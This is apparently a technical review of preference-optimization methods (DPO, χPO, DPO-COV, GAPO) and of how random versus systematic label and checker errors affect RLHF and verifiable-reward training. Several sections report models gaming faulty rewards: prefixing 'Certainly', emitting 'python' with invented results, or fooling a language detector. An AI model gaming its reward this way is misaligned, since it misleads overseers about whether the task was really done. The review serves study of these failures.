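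The paper's coverage assumption, as written, pools responses to all prompts. A reference policy that always answered data questions with tables and other questions with prose would satisfy it, even though no pair would compare a table with prose. A developer needs variation among responses to the same prompt.

### Two features, one of which never varies

Suppose a response's true reward is its accuracy, minus one point if it is a table. The accuracy of the reference policy's responses has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one in a million of them is a table, regardless of accuracy. A dataset of 10,000 pairs of its responses then has a 98% chance of containing no tables.

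The table feature then never varies, so we can learn the value of accuracy from the labels but not the value of a table, as in the earlier example of prose and tables. If we calculate $\kappa$ from the dataset, both it and the bound are infinite, even at a flip rate of zero. If we use the reference policy's true probabilities instead, $\kappa$ is still about 250,000 for a policy that writes tables half the time.

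Now suppose that the reward model learns the value of accuracy perfectly but happens to extrapolate that a table is worth two extra points. The optimal-policy formula gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Gain in accuracy | Share of tables | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.005% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.2% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 38% | 1.03 | −0.12 |
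| 0.10 | 0.40 | 99.8% | 2.40 | −0.60 |

Overoptimization occurs here even though none of the labels are wrong. DPO, cDPO and rDPO have the same loss when the flip rate is zero, so choosing between them makes no difference. Adding more prose pairs wouldn't help either.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Missing comparisons might make overoptimization unavoidable, or current algorithms might not be cautious enough with the comparisons they have. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the second explanation. An algorithm can't learn whether tables are good from comparisons that contain only prose, but it can keep the policy from relying on a guess about them.

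A KL penalty is too weak for this because moving 1% of a policy's probability to very rare responses adds little KL divergence, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors. A stricter measure is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. It is 1 when the policy matches the reference policy and rises to about 101 if that 1% goes to a response the reference policy writes one time in a million. This average is the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant and a scale factor. Huang and colleagues prove that this divergence limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference policy's.

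Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), penalizes both divergences. Repeating DPO's derivation with the new penalty changes one function in the loss. Where DPO has $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\chi$PO has

$$z + \log z.$$

It also clips the resulting margins. The added $z$ matters little for responses that have become less likely, but it dominates for responses that have become much more likely, so a response's probability can grow only in proportion to its reward divided by $\beta$, not exponentially. In the table example at $\beta = 0.1$, if we leave accuracy aside, the mistaken two-point lead would raise the share of tables to about 0.002% instead of 99.8%.

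Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible responses and $n$ pairs:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | 0.5 |
| Good | $1/(2n)$ | 1 |
| Bad | $1/(2n)$ | 0 |
| Common | the rest | 0 |

The two candidate reward functions are the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad responses. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither response appears in the data, in which case both reward functions fit equally well. If training then selects the wrong one, DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the bad response 96% of the probability, while $\chi$PO gives it about 0.5% and the safe response nearly all the rest. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the probability DPO gives the bad response, but it would also keep the policy from moving far enough towards the safe response. In a more elaborate version of the example,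 no value of $\beta$ lets DPO avoid both problems.

With a suitable $\beta$, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of any other policy's by at most order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the other policy's average ratio to the reference policy. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The guarantee is still better than DPO's, which depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

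Given the same set of candidate rewards, DPO and $\chi$PO fit the same reward to the same labels and differ only in the policy they derive from it. $\chi$PO therefore does not correct flipped labels, and if annotators favour length, its guarantee applies to the length-biased reward.

### Distillation from a family of reward models

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) replaces yes-or-no labels with a reward model's scores. If the reward model scores one response 1.5 points above another, training moves the policy's margin towards 1.5 and lowers it if it goes higher. DPO keeps raising the margin for a pair unless something else offsets it.

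A policy trained on a single reward model would still learn from that model's extrapolation errors, so the method can use several reward models and train against the least favourable. Suppose three reward models fit the prose pairs equally well, but the first scores tables three points above prose, the second scores them equally and the third scores tables two points below. We judge each policy by its gain over the reference policy under whichever model makes that gain smallest. Writing more tables than the reference policy lowers the score under the third model, and writing fewer lowers it under the first, so the best policy keeps the same share of tables as the reference policy.

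Fisch and colleagues report that using a family of reward models made policies more robust to distribution shift in the preference annotations. Such a shift differs from random label flips because it can favour one kind of response. But the family protects the true objective only if at least one member is roughly right. If all the models are trained on labels from annotators who favour length, they will probably all give longer responses higher scores.

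### A penalty based on comparison counts

Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty in each response's reward and subtract it from the reward. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) does this with a pessimistic version of DPO. If $u(y)$ is the uncertainty about response $y$, the reward $r(y)$ becomes $r(y) - u(y)$, which multiplies the response's weight in the policy by $e^{-u(y)/\beta}$. A developer can apply this factor to a policy that DPO has already trained.

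The uncertainty $u$ is computed from a graph whose nodes are responses and whose links are weighted by comparison counts. A response has a large $u$ if few comparisons connect it to the others. For two responses that annotators compared only with each other, $u$ is five times larger after 4 comparisons than after 100. The counts do not depend on which response won, so flipping every label would not change this part of the penalty.

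The guarantee requires a connected graph, which excludes the table example. If a developer still used the formula there, a response that nobody had compared would get a penalty of zero, because the formula uses a matrix pseudoinverse that returns zero for an isolated node. The method can therefore handle responses with few comparisons, but it needs a separate rule for those with none.

In a simulated grid with safe and risky actions and uneven comparisons, the pessimistic policy had an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. The language-model test is much weaker evidence because it used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an ambiguity score based on margins instead of the graph. Preference accuracy stayed at 0.58, and Ahmed and colleagues did not measure true reward.

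### New comparisons from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators about the responses that training has made more likely. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy in the table example writes tables 2.2% of the time. If a developer collects 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, about 22 will compare a table with prose. At equal accuracy, tables should win about 6 of these comparisons if they are one point worse, but about 19 if the learned two-point lead is right.

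If 20% of the new labels were flipped at random, the expected counts would be about 8 and 16, still fairly strong evidence against the learned reward. So a few noisy labels on tables are more useful here than any number of perfect labels on prose.

Huang and colleagues agree that fresh feedback mitigates overoptimization, but note that collecting it is costly and often impractical. Fresh feedback also does not correct a bias that the new labels share with the old ones. In the formatting experiments of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, for example, bold text spread faster under iterative DPO than under offline DPO.

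### Corruption, overoptimization and verbosity together

Since these remedies address different errors, a developer may want to combine them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, put three terms into one loss, which they call DPO-COV. With $m$ for DPO's margin, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \omega(|y_w| - |y_l|) + s\big) \;+\; \lambda s \;-\; \beta\eta \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

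The number $s \ge 0$ is an estimate of how far corruption shifted the label, and training sets it separately for each pair to minimize the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ penalizes large shifts. At the optimal $s$, the pair's gradient weight is the same as without the noise term, but capped at $\lambda$. The cap limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the policy, including correct ones. rDPO also makes the weights more even, but by raising all of them.

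The term with $\eta$ addresses overoptimization by raising the probability of preferred responses in the dataset, which leaves less probability for responses outside it. The term with $\omega$ is the length term of Park and colleagues, which addresses verbosity.

The theory assumes that each pair has its own fixed corruption, an amount added to the true difference in reward. This could represent a biased label as well as a careless one, but corruption has to be rare. The bound on lost reward shrinks at the usual rate only if the sizes of the corruptions across all $N$ pairs add up to no more than about $\log N$. Under symmetric noise at a fixed flip rate, or a length bias that affects most pairs, the total grows in proportion to $N$ and the bound does not shrink.

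The theorem shows that the method tolerates rare corruption, but not that the noise term is the reason, so it is weaker evidence for the noise term than the paper suggests. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and $R$ and sets $\lambda$ to at least $\sigma(R)$. With such rewards, no pair's weight can exceed $\sigma(R)$, so the cap never applies and every $s$ is zero.

A coverage coefficient also multiplies the whole bound, as $\kappa$ does for rDPO, even when there is no corruption. The theorem further requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex. Huang and colleagues call conditions of this kind unrealistic for language models and prove that, without convexity, adding a term like the one with $\eta$ to DPO is not enough to prevent overoptimization. Their criticism includes the proposal by Fisch and colleagues.

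Chen and colleagues tested each term alone by training a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. They repeated the test with 25% of the labels flipped at random, and again with three rounds of new comparisons, which another model labelled. In those rounds, they reversed the sign of the overoptimization term to encourage responses outside the existing data, so that the labelling model could compare them. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

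| Terms in the loss | Original labels | 25% flipped | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.61 | 6.50 | 7.87 |
| Noise only | 7.04 | 6.80 | 7.03 |
| Overoptimization only | 5.50 | 5.92 | 6.23 |
| Length only | 7.30 | 6.38 | 6.19 |
| None (DPO) | 6.29 | 6.03 | 6.58 |
| Initial model | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

The noise term beat plain DPO in every column, and with flipped labels it did better alone than with the other two terms. But its advantage may have little to do with flips. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered its score by 0.24 points and plain DPO's by 0.26, so its lead stayed at about 0.75 points. The score for all three terms combined fell by 1.11 points.

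The overoptimization term alone did worse than plain DPO in all three columns. The length term helped in two columns but barely changed response length. On the original labels, the average response length was 706 with this term and 709 under plain DPO, while the noise term alone reduced it to 671. The length penalty was only 0.0005 per token, so a difference of 200 tokens changed the reward by 0.1 points.

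These comparisons do not isolate each term's contribution. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.005$ when testing the noise and overoptimization terms separately, but $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.0005$ in the combined loss, where both terms were much weaker. With AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 prompts, a win rate near 7% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The results are also only final scores at a single $\beta$, without KL divergence measurements. The overoptimization term may have stopped the policy short of its peak, and it might still reduce the decline after that peak under longer training.

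## Experiments that compare random with systematic errors

So far, the evidence that tolerance of random label flips does not extend to systematic bias has come from algebra and from experiments that study one kind of error at a time. A direct comparison would inject both kinds of error at known rates and measure the true objective. The clearest such experiments come from a related field, where a program marks individual answers right or wrong instead of anyone comparing pairs of answers.

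### An arithmetic checker with known faults

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects, but it can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They measured the true reward with an exact check, but trained the models with a checker to which they had added faults. Each model wrote four answers to every problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more probable, so the model learned nothing from a problem if all four answers got the same reward.

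The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems on a single attempt, in percent.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
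| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. The paper concludes that they do not significantly affect final performance, which fits the Qwen results better than the OLMo results. When half of its correct answers were rejected, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run. Training stopped after 500 steps, so it is unclear whether OLMo would have caught up.

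Wrongly rejecting answers that had a particular feature also caused delay, because the models learned to avoid that feature. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

Wrong acceptances did far more damage when the models could trigger them. When the checker accepted near misses, the models soon produced so many of them that almost every answer got a reward of 1. The groups of four then contained no reward differences to learn from, and performance plateaued. With "Certainly" as the trigger, a model opened its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but had little reason to improve. With "python", it wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed.

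The same three patterns appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### When a policy finds the trigger

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above or only those below. The checker then made strictly fewer mistakes, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A plausible reason is that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

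Two properties of a trigger predicted more. One is how often the model already produces it. The other is what the paper calls conditional advantage, the average true score of answers containing the trigger, relative to other answers to the same problem. The researchers used dozens of three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run of OLMo for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

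| Trigger phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers leads to collapse. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model eventually repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it. Phrases associated with correct answers spread along with good arithmetic and then cause a plateau.

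The effect of a fault also depends on the model's prior training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did not harm it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss fault, which only caused a plateau in the other models.

### What the arithmetic results imply for preference labels

These experiments probably understate the harm that random errors do in preference data. The faulty checker's random errors were fresh for each new answer and tended to cancel out over many updates, whereas flipped labels in a preference dataset stay the same throughout training.

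The test of length is also weak evidence about the effect of annotators' preference for long answers. Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, whereas a reward model biased toward length gives a higher score for every extra word. In most of these runs, training was only delayed, and the checker usually accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers. The exception was an interval around 300, close to the length that answers reached under a correct checker. With that interval, the model's answers met the length condition more often and training came closer to a plateau.

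Another difference is that the triggers worked every time, while biased annotators only lean towards a feature. Less reliable triggers did less harm. When "python" worked 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting it. This makes sense because honest arithmetic eventually earns a reward on about 86% of problems, more than a trigger that works half the time. A reward model removes this protection because it learns the annotators' average lean and adds the same bonus to every response with the feature, even though the annotators favored it inconsistently.

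Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The trigger usually persisted even when the arithmetic recovered. In those cases the faulty checker accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so nearly all the learning came from the exact checks. This is encouraging for using small sets of trusted labels, but most open-ended writing in preference data has no exact check.

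### A review of 58 studies

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly from checkers and language-model judges, and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their review is not an independent test of it, but it does extend the pattern to errors that researchers had not injected. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe a language-model judge that accepted responses that only looked like the start of reasoning. After training against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

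The review also covers an experiment closer to biased annotation. Researchers injected eight biases into a judge that scored open-ended responses against a list of criteria. Policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that were less closely related to the task. A short training run could therefore end before the policy starts to exploit a bias.

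A policy cannot trigger every systematic error. For instance, faulty unit tests raised a coding model's training reward without changing its accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers did more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own mistakes, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and 9.8 points at 100%.

Random errors often reduced performance surprisingly little. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But this tolerance may come partly from the model. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from completely random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen some of the test problems before.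 Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards.

### When random errors lower the endpoint

Gupta and Joshi note an exception to their finding about random errors. With a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors can reduce final accuracy as well as slow learning. A short calculation shows why the penalty matters. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong answer's by

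$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

When both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$. Without a KL penalty, a policy can still move all the way towards correct answers as long as $J$ is positive, though more slowly. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If a model starts with 20% of its answers correct and $\beta$ is 0.2, the optimum is 97% correct with a perfect checker ($J = 1$) but only 75% with $J = 0.5$, however long training continues.

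In this idealized case, random errors have exactly the same effect as a larger KL penalty. Either halving $\beta$ or applying a noise correction that doubled the reward would restore the 97%, but neither would add information about which answers are correct.

In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of this loss may have occurred because the researchers turned off clipping, which limits the size of each policy update. In a short test, turning it back on improved the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

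It is still unclear whether random wrong acceptances or random wrong rejections do more harm. At $J = 0.3$, a coding model in another study from the review scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 under a correct checker. In the arithmetic experiment, $J$ was 0.5 in both 50% conditions. Wrong acceptances were slightly worse for Qwen, but wrong rejections were clearly worse for OLMo.

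### Gradient corrections for noisy checkers

Researchers have developed corrections for faulty checkers that closely resemble rDPO. A backward correction replaces the recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J},$$

whose average over random errors equals the true reward. If both error rates are 10%, an accepted answer gets 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. A correct answer then averages exactly 1 and a wrong answer exactly 0. Like rDPO, this needs known error rates, and it becomes noisier as $J$ shrinks.

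The correction uses only the recorded reward, so it can't distinguish an answer that exploits the checker from a correct one. A wrong answer containing "python" gets 1.125, the same as a correct answer. The correction also leaves the ranking of answers within a group unchanged. It would have no effect if developers applied it before subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so they have to apply it afterwards.

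A forward correction needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which developers can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Cai and colleagues tested the correction on wrong rejections that depended on the answer's format, and accuracy rose from 20.4 to 31.2. These errors are systematic, but they don't reward wrong answers. The gains with real checkers were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. When Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers drawn from a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

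According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested either correction on wrong acceptances that a policy could learn to trigger. They found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. The formula gives good reason to expect the corrections to fail on these errors, but this is still a prediction.

### Feature-dependent flips in robot control

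Preference learning for simulated robots is a closer parallel. A teacher compares two short clips of movement, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the labels, and a policy learns from that reward. The simulator also has a true reward, so researchers can measure how well the policy scores on it.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) used this set-up to test RIME, a method for filtering wrong labels. RIME keeps labels that roughly match the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those that strongly contradict them. The researchers flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, either uniformly at random or according to properties of the pairs being compared. The table shows the average true return (higher is better) over five runs with 30% of labels flipped.

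| Where the flips occur | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that differ in the force at the robot's joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and an unsure reward model | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah, flipping the labels for which the reward model's predictions were least certain did much more damage than flipping labels at random. At a 40% flip rate, the return was about 2, compared with 309 under random flips. RIME's filter is naturally weak against these errors because either label is plausible when the prediction is uncertain, so a wrong one is hard to detect. The set of flipped labels also changes as the reward model changes.

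On Walker, however, every kind of feature-dependent flip in the table was easier to handle than random flips. Wrong labels on similar movements may do little harm because the two clips have nearly the same value, as in close calls between two responses. Flips tied to joint forces may be easy to detect because they follow a simple rule.

Feature-dependent flips led to lower returns than random flips in 65 of 96 comparisons, which cover the paper's three main robots and eight kinds of feature-dependent flip. The share varied from 83% at a 10% flip rate to 46% at 20%, with no steady trend. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For one of the eight kinds, the paper reports the "optimum" of several settings for each robot and flip rate, which probably makes that kind look harder than a fixed setting would.

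Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no explicit defence against wrong labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the conditions on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than this on HalfCheetah and better on the other two robots. The paper nevertheless presents the results as a surprising success for the three other methods. The results show that filtering is unreliable under these errors, but not that it is generally harmful.

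In a further test, vision-language models labelled pairs of images from a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest model was wrong on 46% of pairs, mostly when the images were similar. Its labels still led to a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate (values nearer zero are better). With a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, random flips did better, with a return of −22 compared with −158 for the model's labels, though this comparison rests on a single run.

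These experiments show that where errors occur can matter as much as how often they occur. They provide less evidence about length bias or sycophancy, because none of the injected errors makes the teacher consistently prefer a particular feature.

### Does GAPO withstand a length bias?

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) may provide a counterexample. Its method, geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO), gives less weight to pairs whose margins seem fragile. For each batch, GAPO slightly changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, and treats pairs whose own margins drop further as more fragile. It computes margins from the average log-probability per token, without a reference policy.

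Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping labels at random or according to response length. The length-dependent flips create a bias towards shorter responses, unlike the errors in the robot experiments, which don't favour a particular feature. The table shows the percentage of test labels that agreed with each model's implicit reward. Dr. DPO is the distributionally robust method that gives each pair a single weight.

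| Method | No added flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 44.9 |
| GAPO | 66.8 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

The paper describes GAPO as the strongest method under length-dependent flips, although at a 40% flip rate it only ties with DPO, and both are close to guessing. But length-dependent flips did much more harm than random ones under all three methods. At a 20% flip rate, GAPO lost 1.9 points to random flips and 8.5 to length-dependent ones, while DPO lost 0.4 and 9.0. These results support the distinction between random and systematic error more than they challenge it.

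If the longer response originally wins about half the pairs, reversing 40% of all labels in favour of shorter responses would make the shorter one win about 90% of the time. A model could then fit most of the altered labels just by preferring shorter responses, and its accuracy on the original labels would fall to about 50%.

Dr. DPO is the clearest example of a noise-robust method failing on systematic errors. It beat DPO at every random flip rate but fell below it once length-dependent flips reached 20%. At 40%, it ranked most test pairs incorrectly. This may be the same problem that filters have when most labels share a bias.

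GAPO did better, but part of its advantage has nothing to do with bias, since it led DPO by 3.5 points without any added flips. With length-dependent flips, its lead was 11.6 points at a 10% flip rate, 4.0 at 20%, 2.3 at 30% and zero at 40%. Only the 10% result shows much added robustness, and it depends on an oddly low score for DPO, which was less accurate at 10% than at any higher rate tested.

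The way GAPO weights pairs also suggests only modest protection. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, mislabelled pairs ended the first epoch with an average weight 16.9% below that of correct pairs, so they made up about 17% of the total weight instead of 20%. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 70% had correct labels.

None of the length-dependent tests measured the quality of the policy's responses. Accuracy on preference labels is a weak substitute, since Rafailov and colleagues found it almost unrelated to win rate among DPO models of the same size. Cho and colleagues did report length-controlled win rates for Mistral-7B. With 20% random flips, the win rate was 27.8% with GAPO and 25.1% with SimPO, the reference-free method on which GAPO builds. Without added flips, the figures were 35.7% and 32.1%. The flips therefore lowered the win rate by about 8 points for GAPO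 and 7 for SimPO, so GAPO was better in both conditions but no more robust to the flips.

### Systematic errors in ratings

Some experiments use "systematic" for errors that would not change a preference label at all. In Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, a small model learns to predict a person's rating of a response from the scores of ten language-model judges. Another language model plays the people, using 14 personas such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. The researchers then replaced some of the personas with distorted versions:

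| Distortion | Effect on ratings out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Consistently up to 2 points too high or too low |
| Random noise | Random variation of 3 points either way |
| Scale compression | Squeezed from the range 0–10 into 2–8 |

The paper reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the model explains. It was about 0.58 without distortion and stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the personas had random noise, but fell below 0.40 when 50% had systematic bias or compression. The paper concludes that its method handles random noise better than systematic distortion. However, these results come from different shares of distorted personas, and the errors also differ in size.

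The conclusion does not transfer to preference pairs, because only the order of the two responses matters. Suppose a person would rate two responses 7 and 5. Adding 2 points to both gives 9 and 7, and compressing the scale gives 6.2 and 5. The order stays the same in both cases, so a preference label based on these ratings would still be correct. Of the three distortions, only random noise could reverse the label. If different people rated the two responses, a harsh or generous rater could also reverse it, but this error would favour whichever response the generous rater saw, rather than long or flattering responses in particular.

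Graded comparisons raise a similar issue. Some datasets record whether a response is slightly, clearly or significantly better than another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model such grades with a series of learned thresholds. In one version of their model, the probability of a grade at or below level $k$ is

$$\sigma(\zeta_k - s),$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for that level and $s$ is the reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. An error of one level often changes the strength of a preference without changing the winner. If such errors are equally likely to go up or down, they favour no feature, and a model that tolerates them has shown tolerance of something much closer to random noise than to bias.

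The thresholds can absorb a directional error that is the same in every comparison. If annotators favor whichever response comes first by a constant amount $c$, then $s$ becomes $s + c$, and moving every threshold down by $c$ fits the labels equally well without changing the reward. A preference for longer responses instead adds $b\,[f(y_1) - f(y_2)]$, which varies from pair to pair. No fixed set of thresholds can absorb that, so the model fits the grades by learning $r + bf$, just as it would from yes-or-no labels.
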